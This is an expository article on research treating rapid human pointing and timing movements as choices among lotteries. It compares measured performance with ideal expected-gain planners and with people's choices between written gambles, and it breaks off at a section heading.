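# Human movement planning as near-optimal decision making under risk

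## How is touching a target a decision under risk?

Research on movement planning under risk asks how people choose a movement when they cannot control exactly where it will end and some of the possible endpoints have bad consequences. This research in psychology and neuroscience takes its mathematics from economics and statistics, where "risk" means that a choice determines only the probabilities of its outcomes. Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor control is decision-making*, give the example of a wine glass tipping over at a dinner party. The diner sees it only from the corner of an eye, and a hand moving fast enough to catch it will not go exactly where the diner aims it. The attempt could save the wine or spill it on a neighbour's clothes.

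Much of the work on this subject goes back to a task that Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy published in 2003. A green circle and a red circle, partly overlapping, appear somewhere on a touch screen, and the participant has 700 milliseconds to touch the screen. A touch inside the green circle earns 100 points. A touch inside the red circle loses 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition, and the participant knows the penalty beforehand. Where the circles overlap, both the reward and the penalty apply. A touch outside both circles earns nothing, and a late touch incurs a large penalty. The points are worth real money, 2.5 cents per 100 points according to *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010).

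At that speed, a person's touches scatter. If someone aims at the centre of the green circle a hundred times, the touches form a cloud several millimetres across, and some miss the circle. The participant can choose where the middle of the cloud goes but not where any single touch lands. Researchers call the middle of the cloud the aim point. They calculate it by averaging where a person's touches land for a given display, and they assume the person aimed there.

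Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, compare three possible aim points. A participant who aims close to the red circle often pays the penalty. One who aims far to the other side rarely pays it, but many touches also miss the green circle and earn nothing. The best aim point lies between these, slightly beyond the centre of the green circle on the side away from the red.

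### Every aim point is a lottery

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is a lottery, and a guaranteed $45 is a lottery with only one outcome. The expected gain of a lottery is the average amount it would pay over many repetitions. It equals the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, which is $50 for the coin flip and $45 for the guaranteed payment.

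Wolpert and Landy note that most people offered this choice take the $45. That need not be a mistake, because a person may not value money in proportion to its amount. Expected utility accounts for this by averaging how much the person values each outcome, weighted by its probability. Suppose someone values money by its square root. The coin flip is then worth half the square root of 100, or 5, and the sure $45 is worth about 6.7. This person maximises expected utility by taking the $45, even though the coin flip's expected gain is $5 higher.

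Now go back to the touch screen. The two circles divide it into four regions: green only, the overlap, red only, and everything else. Once a person has settled on an aim point, the scatter of the person's hand fixes the probability of landing in each region, and the rules of the task fix the payoff. Four payoffs with four probabilities are a lottery. Trommershäuser, Landy and Maloney (2006), in *Sensori-motor choices based on a rapid judgment of expected gain*, write its expected gain as

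EG = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + p₃G₃ + p₄G₄,

where pᵢ is the chance of landing in region i and Gᵢ is what that region pays. Planning a movement toward the display is, in their words, "formally equivalent" to maximising this sum.

Moving the aim point by a millimetre changes all four probabilities and so creates a different lottery. The participant therefore chooses from a continuum of lotteries, one for every point on the screen, in well under a second. Participants also aren't told the probabilities, as they would be if offered "a 50% chance of $100", so they have to know from experience how much their reaches scatter when they aim for the green circle.

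*Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Modulates Risk-Attitude* places the formulas for economic lotteries and movements side by side, and they differ in one way. The expected payoff of a lottery is a sum over a short list of outcomes, while that of a movement is an integral, because a single action can have infinitely many outcomes. In the touching task, only the landing places are infinitely many, and there are at most four payoffs. The same idea applies when the outcome includes more than a landing place. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, it also includes how the fingertip passes an obstacle on its way to the target. Each planned path still has a probability distribution over outcomes, so the planner is in effect choosing among distributions.

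In this task, the experimenter uses coloured circles to set how much each error counts, which is usually unspecified in everyday movement. Wolpert and Landy show why this matters by comparing two reaches that each miss a target by 2 cm with two that miss by 1 cm and 3 cm. If the harm of a miss grows with the square of the distance, the first pair is better (8 against 10). If harm is proportional to distance, the pairs tie. If it grows with the square root, the second pair is slightly better (2.73 against 2.83). Nobody can say which way of moving is best without knowing which rule applies.

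### The 2003 model

The model applies statistical decision theory, a mathematical method for selecting the best action under uncertainty. Maloney and Zhang date the theory to a 1954 book by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick and identify von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on games as its immediate stimulus. One of the theory's main components is a gain function, which defines what each action earns in each state of the world. In the touching task, the experimenters set this function by drawing circles and assigning points to them.

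Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy begin with a formula for the expected gain of a whole movement plan S:

Γ(S) = Σᵢ Gᵢ P(Rᵢ | S) + G_timeout P(timeout | S) + λB(S)

The first term is the lottery again, with the payoff of each region Rᵢ multiplied by the chance that plan S brings the finger into it before time runs out. The regions here are the two whole circles, so a touch in the overlap counts once for each. The second term is the penalty for being late times the chance of being late. In the third term, B(S) is the physical effort of the movement, and λ converts that effort into points.

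People do care about effort. Wolpert and Landy describe an experiment in which participants had to produce a set total force with two fingers, and in dividing the work they gave far more weight to saving effort than to reducing variability. But in the touching task the candidate aim points lie only millimetres apart. A reach to one of them takes practically the same effort as a reach to another and runs practically the same risk of being late. The last two terms are then constants, and adding the same constant to every option does not change which option is best. What remains depends only on the aim point (x, y):

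Γ(x, y) = Σᵢ Gᵢ P(Rᵢ | x, y)

To get the probabilities, the model needs the shape of the scatter. In the 2003 data the touches followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that was equally wide in every direction, so a single number describes it. That number is the standard deviation σ, the person's motor variability. The probability density of landing at (x′, y′) when aiming at (x, y) is

p(x′, y′ | x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) exp(−[(x′ − x)² + (y′ − y)²] / 2σ²).

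With this distribution about 39% of touches land within σ of the aim point and about 86% within 2σ. The chance of hitting a circle is the integral of the density over the circle's area:

P(Rᵢ | x, y) = ∬ p(x′, y′ | x, y) dx′ dy′, taken over Rᵢ.

Some people's touches scatter more in one direction than the other. *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes with Multiple Regions* (Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues, 2004) lists one participant with a standard deviation of 3.42 mm horizontally and 4.32 mm vertically. The method still works, using a separate standard deviation for each direction.

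In the last step, a computer calculates the expected gain Γ for every possible aim point and picks the point with the highest value. Plotting expected gain as height above the screen gives a surface called the gain landscape, with a hill near the green circle and, when the penalty is large, a pit around the red one. The best aim point is the top of the hill. Wu and colleagues point out that each person has a different landscape because the surface depends on σ. With one red circle and one green circle, the top always lies on the straight line through their centres, so the computer only needs to search along that line. Wu and colleagues added a second penalty region with a different penalty so that the search could not be limited in this way.

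### One participant's numbers

Take the participant whom the 2003 data list as S2. The circles had a radius R of 9 mm, and S2's variance σ² was 23.36 mm², which makes σ about 4.83 mm. (One figure caption prints 4.83 as the variance. The table of results shows that it is the standard deviation, and a variance that small would mean S2 almost never missed.)

When the red circle costs nothing, the best aim is the centre of the green circle, and the integral has a simple solution:

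P(hit) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²) = 1 − exp(−81 / 46.72) ≈ 0.82

If each hit earns 100 points, S2 should average about 82 points per touch, and the paper reports 82.1. The small difference comes from rounding the radius, which Zhang and colleagues report as 8.97 mm.

Now suppose that touching the red circle loses 100 points, and that its centre is one radius from the green circle's centre. If S2 still aims at the green centre, the model gives a 48% chance of touching green only (+100), a 34% chance of touching the overlap (100 − 100 = 0), a 5% chance of touching red only (−100) and a 13% chance of missing both (0). This lottery has an expected gain of about 43 points. If the penalty rises to 500, the overlap scores −400 and red alone −500, so the same aim point loses about 112 points per touch on average.

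S2 can score much higher by aiming farther from the red circle. The best scores in the table were published in 2003, and the other figures follow from the formulas above.

| Penalty | Best aim point, from green centre | Chance of touching green | Chance of touching red | Best expected score | Score when aiming at green centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mm | 82% | 39% | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 100 | about 3.8 mm | 73% | 15.5% | 57.6 | about 43 |
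| 500 | about 8 mm | 46% | 3.2% | 30.2 | about −112 |

With the 500-point penalty, the aim point that gives the highest expected score is almost on the far edge of the green circle, even though S2 should expect to miss the green more often than not when aiming there. If S2 kept the aim point that suits a penalty of 100, S2 would lose nearly 5 points per touch once the penalty became 500.

Near the best aim point, however, the expected score changes little. With a penalty of 100, any aim point on the line between roughly 3 and 4.3 mm from the green centre gives an expected score within a point of the maximum. This limits what we can infer about a person from a good score. Zhang and colleagues simulated a planner that used the correct spread of touches but wrongly assumed that they fall evenly over a disc instead of thinning out from the middle. Across six versions of the 2003 display, its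 aim points were off by less than 1 mm on average, and it earned 97.0% of the maximum.

### What "optimal" means here

In this work, optimal planning means making the best use of a noisy hand. Researchers measure a person's scatter and work out the best aim point for an ideal planner with the same scatter. Two of the participants in Wu and colleagues' study had standard deviations of 3.24 mm and 5.75 mm. Touching a 9 mm circle with no penalty, both would be optimal if they aimed at the centre, but the first could expect about 98 points a touch and the second about 70. A participant with a shaky hand can aim optimally and still score less than a steady one who aims badly.

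The comparison is fair only if people have had a chance to learn how much their touches scatter, so the experiment begins with several hundred practice touches. During practice, touching the green circle earns a reward and touching the red circle carries no penalty. By the end, participants can meet the time limit and have reduced their scatter as far as they can. As Maloney and Zhang describe it, only the gain function changes when the penalties begin, so participants who have learned their scatter have the information they need to work out where to aim.

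Calling the aim point that maximises expected gain "optimal" also assumes that the value of points to the person is proportional to their number. Otherwise, maximising expected gain is not the same as maximising expected utility. The assumption seems reasonable for stakes of a few cents, because a utility curve that bends noticeably between $0 and $100 is nearly straight between 0 and 12.5 cents. But someone who disliked losses as such, however small, would sensibly aim further from the red circle than the point that maximises expected gain.

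Most people in 2003 scored close to the ideal, but we can't tell from their scores how they did it. Maloney and Zhang distinguish between using the theory as a benchmark for anyone with the same eyes and hands and using it to describe how the brain chooses a movement. People could meet the benchmark even if the description were wrong, since a planner that never computes an integral might aim at nearly the same spot.

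## How close do people come to the best aim, and where do they fall short?

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy published two papers on the touching task in 2003. In the first, participants' winnings came within 8% of the model's prediction. In the second, five people took part in two experiments and did very well in one but noticeably worse in the other.

In experiment 1, each of the five people made about 720 touches, or about 40 in each of 18 conditions (six arrangements of the red and green circles, each with a penalty of 0, 100 or 500 points). Efficiency ranged from 97.6% to 107.7%, and nobody's winnings differed significantly from those of an ideal planner with the same scatter. However, three of the five shifted their aim significantly too much or too little.

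Efficiency can exceed 100% because the ideal planner's score is an average over endless repetitions, while a real person gets only a few hundred touches. If S2, the participant in the worked example, faced that display 240 times at each penalty and aimed perfectly throughout, the total would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4%, so 107.7% would be lucky but not extraordinary. Much of this variation comes from the 500-point penalty, because a single penalty cancels the expected winnings from about 16 touches.

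### Rotated displays and a second red circle

Experiment 2 used rotated displays and displays with two red circles. Efficiency fell to between 77.0% and 95.1%, and four of the five people scored significantly below the optimum. The researchers attributed this to a constant pointing bias, in which a person's touches land slightly to one side of the best spot, in the same direction on every display.

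The model's formulas show how this could happen. Suppose S2 faces a 500-point penalty and every touch lands 2 mm too low. This error lowers the expected score by about 3% if the red circle is to the left of the green one, but by about 21% if it is directly below. Rotating the display can therefore expose a bias that previously had almost no effect on the score. The loss is smaller with smaller penalties, so a 2 mm bias could account for the milder shortfalls in experiment 2. An efficiency of 77% would probably require a larger bias or a display that leaves less room for error, such as some displays with a second red circle.

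Rotation by itself doesn't seem to confuse people. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the red circle could appear above, below, left or right of the target, and people shifted their aim away from it by similar amounts in all four cases.

Still, a constant bias is a failure to find the best aim. By experiment 2, these people had made several hundred practice touches and about 720 scored ones. A planner who noticed that the touches kept landing low would have aimed higher. The explanation makes the shortfall look more like poor calibration than poor judgement of risk, but 77% is still below optimal performance.

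### A poor aim can still earn a good score

In experiment 1, three people aimed significantly off the best point and still won about as much as an ideal planner. This is less surprising once we work out what a small aiming error costs. Here is the cost to S2 of aiming 2 mm away from the best point, along the line through the centres of the two circles:

| Penalty | Best expected score | Loss from aiming 2 mm too close to red | Loss from aiming 2 mm too far from red |
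|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 57.6 | 7% | 7% |
| 500 | 30.2 | 21% | 15% |

With no penalty, expected gain is nearly flat over a broad area around its maximum, so S2 could aim 2 mm off centre without a noticeable effect on the score. With a penalty of 500, expected gain falls much more steeply away from the maximum, especially towards the red circle.

A high penalty should make winnings a better test of aim, but it also makes them much noisier. Over 40 touches with a penalty of 500, S2's average score has a standard error of about 15 points, which is half the expected score. The same 40 touches would be enough to locate S2's aim point to within about 0.8 mm in each direction. Aim points are therefore much stronger evidence, and in 2003 they made people's performance look worse than the winnings did.

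These results don't show whether a small loss matters to the person who incurs it. *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit* (Zhang, Wu and Maloney, 2010) quotes a remark by von Winterfeldt and Edwards that a 5% loss may be substantial for one person and negligible for another. Someone who stops adjusting 2 mm from the best aim point may be unable to do better, or may not think a couple of points are worth the effort.

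### Choosing when to arrive

The 2003 task fixed the time available, so participants only had to choose where to aim. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) let people choose how long to take. Sixteen students reached for a circle whose value fell steadily to zero from the moment it appeared. A slower reach was more likely to hit the circle but earned less for a hit.

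In an earlier session, the researchers had measured how often each person hit the circle under four different time limits. They used this to estimate each person's trade-off between speed and accuracy, and from that the best arrival time. For eight of the students, the circle's value fell from 100 points to zero over either 1,000 or 770 milliseconds. The other eight faced the same slow decline and a much steeper one, from 200 points to zero in 606 milliseconds. To do well on the steep one, they had to move almost as fast as they ever had in training.

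Thirteen of the sixteen people won amounts that Dean and colleagues could not distinguish from the optimum. The test was fairly lenient because it used 99% confidence intervals, and a wide interval makes it easier for a person to count as optimal. Among the first eight students, efficiency ranged from 62% to 119%, with a median of 101.5%.

Most people also arrived slightly late. The first eight were on average 23 milliseconds later than the best time when the value fell slowly and 35 milliseconds later when it fell faster. They lost only about 0.7 and 1.2 points per reach as a result. Dean and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the effort of moving faster or given up a little expected gain to win more often. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022), in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, argue that people make a compromise between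 gain and success in a different task, where they start reaching before they know which of two targets will count.

Arrival times also vary, and they vary more as movements get longer. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, tested whether people allow for this. Five people, one of them an author, had to touch a target within a narrow window centred on 650 milliseconds. Success earned 12 cents. Arriving much too early cost 36 cents in some conditions, and arriving much too late cost the same in others. The researchers added random error, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, to every recorded time without telling the participants. Participants saw the altered time after each reach, so they could learn how variable their results were.

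An optimal planner would allow for both the added error and the natural growth in scatter. Hudson and colleagues compared this optimal account with five others in which people ignored or misjudged part of the scatter. The arrival times favoured the optimal account over the other five combined by nearly 15 to 1, and the result did not depend on any one participant. The researchers also tried to compare the accounts using winnings, but they could not distinguish them because the gain curves were too flat.

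### Did people find the best aim by trial and error?

Perhaps participants shifted their aim away from the red circle whenever they hit it, and shifted it back whenever they missed the green one. That could bring them close to the best aim point without any planning.

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy give two reasons to doubt that people learn where to aim by trial and error. Someone who did so would start in the wrong place and gradually improve, but the researchers found no drift in people's aim within blocks of trials. Participants also had very little to learn from, because when the penalty was 500 they touched the red circle on fewer than 1 trial in 100, or about twice in 240 touches.

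A fast learner might settle on an aim within a few touches and show no visible drift. Hudson and colleagues checked for something like this by simulating a person who learns from each result. The simulated person moved the planned arrival time three steps away from the penalty zone after a penalty, and one step back after a miss on the other side. The steps shrank each time the direction changed.

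The simulation's average arrival times were roughly the same as the real participants', so the averages alone could not rule out constant adjustment of the plan. But this adjustment made each simulated reach depend on the reaches before it, and it made the simulated scatter larger than the scatter in training in 17 of 20 cases. The human data showed neither effect. *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* likewise reports no significant correlation between reaches up to 15 trials apart.

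This makes a good case against gradual correction during the scored trials. It says much less about what people had already learned in practice.

### Where people fall short

Dekker and Nardini (2015), in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, repeated the touching task with 15 adults and 48 children aged 6 to 11. The adults again performed close to the optimum. The children aimed too close to the penalty circle and lost points. Their ability to compare the sizes of losses and estimate their chances of hitting a circle was too good to explain these errors. Dekker and Nardini suggest that children may have trouble combining losses and probabilities while planning a movement, or may choose actions by a different standard.

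Adults also miss the best aim when the payoffs change. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, asked 37 people to press a button at a chosen moment after a signal. In one condition, the reward rose steadily to 100 points at 2,300 milliseconds and then dropped to zero. Because people's timing varies, they needed to aim well before the peak. The best average time was about 2,030 milliseconds, but people pressed at 2,146. In the mirror-image condition, pressing before 2,300 milliseconds earned nothing, and the reward declined slowly afterwards. The best average time was then about 2,612 milliseconds, but people pressed at 2,495.

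In both conditions people shifted their aim away from the cliff, but only by about 60% of the optimal amount. Of the 28 people who faced a cliff, 27 aimed too close to it. Their average scores were still about 92% and 96% of the optimum, another case where a large error in aim lowered the score only slightly.

Ota and colleagues contrast this with two conditions in which the payoffs were symmetric around 2,300 milliseconds and people's timing was close to optimal. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because with symmetric payoffs the best time is 2,300 milliseconds however much a person's timing varies, so people can get it right without allowing for that variation. Asymmetric payoffs also can't be enough to cause failure, because Hudson and colleagues put the penalty on one side too and their participants did well.

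The button-pressers' errors might reflect a lack of incentive, since they played for points and not money. They also had only 10 practice trials and 100 trials with symmetric payoffs before they met the cliff, but people can remain suboptimal after much more practice. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) gave 15 people 2,250 trials with a cliff. Their timing became less variable and their scores rose, but 10 of the 15 were still suboptimal at the end. Some pressed too close to the cliff and others too far from it, and people tended to keep the same kind of error from the first day to the last.

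Showing people their own scatter did not fix the problem either, according to *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*. Competition did help in *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, and *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* supports this. So at least some of these errors are habits that people can change under the right conditions.

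### Two movements in a row

People also fall short when they must divide a fixed amount of time between two targets. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney reported in 2009 that people did not give more time to the more valuable target, even when it was worth five times as much. Some changed their timing in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people just needed practice at dividing their time. Eight people completed 800 training trials in which they had to split 600 milliseconds between two reaches in four different ways. Then they could divide the time as they liked, with one target sometimes worth 50 points and the other 10. Seven of the eight used the same split whatever the targets were worth, and the one who didn't knew something about the hypothesis.

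Despite this stubbornness, the seven won as much as the model predicted for an ideal planner, and sometimes more. Based on their accuracy in training, it should have lowered their expected gain by a median of 13% in at least one condition, but their touches became more accurate once they could choose how to divide the time.

In a second experiment, four new people first chose their own timing and then had to reproduce it on demand. Their timing was nearly the same, but having to follow it reduced expected gain by about 17%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that people have one especially accurate way of making the double movement, with a fixed split. If they are right, changing the split would reduce accuracy, so keeping it could be the best choice.

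That would mean that an apparent failure was a success, though the evidence for a single preferred movement is still indirect. It also exposes a weakness in every test of this kind, because researchers have to estimate how well a person would have done with a plan they didn't choose. If researchers measure scatter under different conditions, the ideal they compare the person with may be better or worse than the best that person's body allows.

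### What separates the successes from the failures

Adults do best when they make a single movement, each region has a fixed payoff, and the best aim point lies in or near the target. They do worse when the best aim point looks wrong. Ota and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Wu, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy in which people aimed well when the best point was inside the target, but would not aim into a penalty circle when the best point was there. O'Brien and Ahmed found in 2013 that people also went too close to a point where the payoff dropped sharply, both when they reached with an arm and when they moved their whole body.

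The size of the required adjustment may also matter. The seven people in *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* were close to optimal in most conditions, but when the best path needed the largest detour, they detoured only a little over half as far as they should have. Effort could explain this, since a longer detour takes more work, but it can't explain the button-pressing errors, because pressing a button takes the same effort at any moment.

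## Are people better at moving than at choosing between gambles?

In a 2008 review, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy compared their touching experiments with economic experiments in which people choose between lotteries. People choosing between lotteries often misjudge the probability of rare events and fail to pick the one with the highest expected gain. In movement tasks with the same mathematical structure, people often come close to the highest expected gain they could achieve.

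It would be strange if people were good at planning movements but bad at choosing between gambles. Jarvstad (2012) points out in *The optimality of perception and cognition* that our ancestors would then have been much better at choosing where to step on a rocky ridge than at choosing which prey to hunt.

### How choices between lotteries go wrong

Much of the evidence that people choose badly comes from pairs of problems like this one, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979:

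- an 80% chance of £4,000, or £3,000 for certain
- a 20% chance of £4,000, or a 25% chance of £3,000

Most people take the certain £3,000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of £4,000 in the second. Either choice makes sense on its own, but no way of valuing money explains both. Write u(x) for how much a person values £x, and let u(0) be zero. Taking the certain £3,000 means that

u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000).

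Dividing both sides by 4 gives

0.25 u(3000) > 0.2 u(4000),

so someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain £3,000 must also take the 25% chance of £3,000.

People who switch break the independence axiom, one of the conditions that preferences must meet to fit expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, provided that the other 75% has the same outcome in both cases. The second problem is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Economists call the switch a common-ratio effect because both probabilities shrink by the same ratio.

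Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was probability weighting, which means that people treat a probability as larger or smaller than it is. A common formula for this, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

where p is the real probability and w(p) is the weight it gets. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, probabilities under about 37% get too much weight and those above it get too little. With γ = 0.65, for example, 1% counts as 7%, 20% as 26%, 25% as 29% and 80% as 69%. Even someone who valued money in proportion to its amount would then prefer the certain £3,000 (3,000 against 2,743) and the 20% chance of £4,000 (1,024 against 871).

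### Why might movement be different?

The 2008 review suggested two differences that might matter. In a movement task, the uncertainty comes from the person's own body, while in an economic task it comes from something outside, such as a card draw. People also learn how accurate their movements are by practising, but read the probabilities of a lottery from a description.

Learning from experience does change how people choose. Jarvstad describes a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues with two buttons on a computer. One had a 10% chance of paying €32, and the other always paid €3. About half of people take the certain €3 when they read a description of such a choice, but about 80% took it when they learned the payoffs by pressing the buttons, as if they gave the rare prize too little weight.

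So experience seems to replace one bias with another, and can't by itself explain near-optimal performance. Part of the effect may come from unlucky samples, since someone who presses the first button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the €32. Unlucky samples matter less in the touching task, where people practise hundreds of times.

The experiments differ in other ways too. People in movement experiments make the same choice many times, see the results and earn money. People in the classic economic experiments answered each hypothetical question once and got no feedback. Maloney, Trommershäuser and Landy acknowledged such differences in 2007. A fair comparison would give the same people the same lotteries both as movement tasks and as choices between gambles.

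### The same lotteries as numbers and as targets

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, made this comparison. People first practised hitting a target under a time limit while the researchers measured their scatter. The researchers could then give each person any chance of hitting a target by adjusting its width. For one participant, S2, whose standard deviation was 4.83 mm, a tall bar 12.4 mm wide gives an 80% chance of a hit and one 2.4 mm wide gives a 20% chance. A bar with a prize attached is a motor lottery, and people chose which of two such bars they would rather try to hit.

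In their first experiment, people were more risk seeking with motor lotteries, or more willing to accept a lower chance of winning for a larger prize. According to Jarvstad, people in the experiment violated the independence axiom to a similar extent in both forms of lottery.

The second experiment measured how each person valued money and weighted probabilities. Wu, Delgado and Maloney used 120 pairs of lotteries, with prizes from $30 to $150 and probabilities from 20% to 96%. More than half of the pairs formed common-ratio ladders. The lowest pair in one ladder offered a 24% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $36. The other pairs kept the same prizes but doubled, tripled or quadrupled both probabilities, up to a 96% chance of $30 or an 80% chance of $36.

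The researchers fitted these choices with cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. Their model raised each prize to a power to represent how much the person valued it, and weighted its probability with Prelec's formula. It also allowed for inconsistent choices.

How people valued money did not differ systematically between the two forms, but how they weighted probabilities did. With written lotteries, they gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as in earlier research, but with motor lotteries they did the opposite.

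To show how this affects choices, the table gives the worth of each lottery to two hypothetical people who value money in proportion to its amount. One has γ = 0.65, which gives the written pattern, and the other has γ = 1.2, which gives the motor pattern. These values are illustrative and are not the study's estimates.

| Choice | Written pattern (γ = 0.65) | Motor pattern (γ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
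| 96% chance of $30, or 80% chance of $36 | 26.5 against 24.7: takes the $30 lottery | 29.4 against 30.5: takes the $36 lottery |
| 24% chance of $30, or 20% chance of $36 | 8.5 against 9.2: takes the $36 lottery | 6.5 against 6.1: takes the $30 lottery |

At high probabilities, the person with the motor pattern takes the riskier lottery, so a difference in weighting can make people look more risk seeking even if they value money in the same way. But both people switch lotteries between the top and bottom rungs, so both break the independence axiom. People's motor choices therefore had a different distortion but did not fit expected utility any better in principle.

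None of these switches would change a person's expected winnings, because the two lotteries on each rung have the same expected gain ($28.80 at the top and $7.20 at the bottom). A researcher who judged the choices only by expected winnings would therefore find no errors.

### Winnings or axioms?

Movement researchers usually compare a person's winnings with those of an ideal planner, while economists more often look for violations of an axiom. In *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014) argue that this difference makes it premature to say that people are better at moving than at choosing between gambles.

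Kahneman and Tversky's two problems above illustrate the objection. Someone who makes the usual choices can expect £3,000 from the first and £800 from the second. The best possible total is £4,000, so their efficiency is 95%, which would be a good score in a touching experiment. In another example, from Jarvstad and colleagues, most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The expected gain from the certain amount is only $9, or 0.4%, lower.

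Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues applied the same measures to both kinds of choice, and to mental arithmetic, in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good* (2013). In the arithmetic task, people had to add four numbers quickly, and an answer counted as a hit if it was close enough to the right one. A wider allowed margin of error made a hit more likely, just as a wider bar did in pointing.

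In the experiment described in Jarvstad's thesis, eighteen people practised pointing and arithmetic. They then made 120 choices between two lotteries in each of three forms: bars to hit, sums to solve and written probabilities. The researchers used each person's accuracy to match the probabilities across the forms. People got no feedback on their choices but knew they would play one for real money.

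In each form, people chose the lottery with the higher expected gain about 75% of the time, and their efficiency was about 92%. Statistical comparisons favoured equal efficiency over a difference by a factor of 3.6 to 5.6. People chose better when the difference in expected gain was larger, so their mistakes tended to reduce their expected gain only slightly.

A score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds. In nearly all of these pairs, one lottery had the better chance and the other had the bigger prize, so even someone choosing by coin toss would have an efficiency of about 75% if the chances and prizes were spread evenly over their ranges. On that assumption, people closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and perfect choice. The result is good evidence against a large difference in efficiency between written and motor lotteries, but people could have reached the same score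 in different ways.

The weighting curves differed. As in 2009, people seemed to give small probabilities too much weight in written lotteries and too little in motor ones. People also gave small probabilities too little weight in the arithmetic task, so the difference doesn't depend on movement.

### Do people know how accurate they are?

The difference in weighting could come from subjects' wrong beliefs about their own accuracy. If S2 thought the standard deviation of their touches was 6 mm instead of 4.83 mm, a bar with a 20% chance of a hit would seem to have a 16% chance. S2 would avoid that bar even if they weighted probabilities perfectly. A researcher who assumed S2 knew the real chance would conclude that S2 gave small probabilities too little weight.

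During practice, Jarvstad and colleagues asked people to set targets they thought they would hit 95%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5% of the time. Most people made the targets wider than necessary, which means they underestimated their accuracy. When the researchers used these beliefs in place of the real probabilities, they found that people weighted small probabilities similarly in all three forms.

This may not fully explain the 2009 result. Someone who underestimates their accuracy should also underestimate their chance of hitting easy targets, but Wu, Delgado and Maloney found that people gave large probabilities too much weight. That may be partly due to the formula they used, Prelec's curve, which can't lower small probabilities without raising large ones. They had also checked people's beliefs and found them accurate on average. Jarvstad replies that an accurate average can hide large individual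 errors. That is true, but if those errors cancel out across the group, it is hard to see why they would shift the group's choices in one direction.

Maloney, one of the researchers behind the 2003 experiments, has since accepted a related criticism. In 2013, he and his co-authors, including Zhang, wrote that the studies reporting near-optimal performance were not very sensitive tests of what people know about the scatter in their own movements.

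Differences between people may also matter more than differences between tasks. After removing three outliers, Jarvstad could predict a person's choices in one form of the task better from their own choices in another form than from other people's choices in the same form. In an earlier experiment, five people decided how long to spend on judging motion, doing arithmetic or mentally rotating shapes. Their efficiency was similar across the tasks, and someone who was too hasty in one tended to be too hasty in the others.

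A later review, *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making*, notes that comparisons of written and motor lotteries change both the source of the uncertainty, from the outside world to the person's own body, and its presentation, from a number to the width of a bar. The arithmetic task helps separate these changes a little, because the uncertainty was internal but people saw the target as a range of numbers. Telling people in numbers how often they hit each bar would be a more direct test.

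### Adding an option that nobody should want

Farmer, El-Deredy and colleagues (2015), in *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, looked for a different violation in motor lotteries, the attraction effect. Suppose you can't decide between a fast car and an economical one. If a dealer adds a third car that is slightly slower and less economical than the fast one, you become more likely to choose the fast one. The added car is called a decoy. The effect can't happen to someone who values each option separately, because adding a worse option doesn't change the value of the other two.

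Farmer and colleagues had 61 students practise hitting a bar 100 times. The students then chose between a safe lottery, with a 70% chance of £20, and a risky one, with a 30% chance of £75. In some trials they first saw a decoy lottery, which had a chance 15 percentage points lower and a prize £5 smaller than one of these two. The decoy then disappeared, and they had two seconds to choose.

With motor lotteries, students chose the safe option 73% of the time after seeing a decoy that resembled it, and 62% of the time after seeing one that resembled the risky option. With written lotteries, the figures were 70% and 57%. The shifts of 11 and 13 percentage points did not differ significantly.

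The effect might be a sensible response to uncertainty. Three options can be ranked in six ways. If you can see that the safe lottery beats the decoy, three rankings remain, and the safe lottery beats the risky one in two of them. Farmer and colleagues suggest that people use this clue when they can't calculate expected gain exactly and the options seem about equally good, in which case a wrong choice would lose them little.

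But in their own experiment, the options were matched only on how attractive people in a pilot study found them. The safe lottery had an expected gain of £14 and the risky one £22.50. Someone who chose the safe motor lottery 73% of the time would have an efficiency of only about 72%. This need not be irrational, since people can dislike risk and still maximize expected utility. The prizes were also imaginary, and the students never had to hit the targets they chose. Still, people can choose motor lotteries with much lower expected gains than the alternatives.

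### Choosing a target and choosing where to aim

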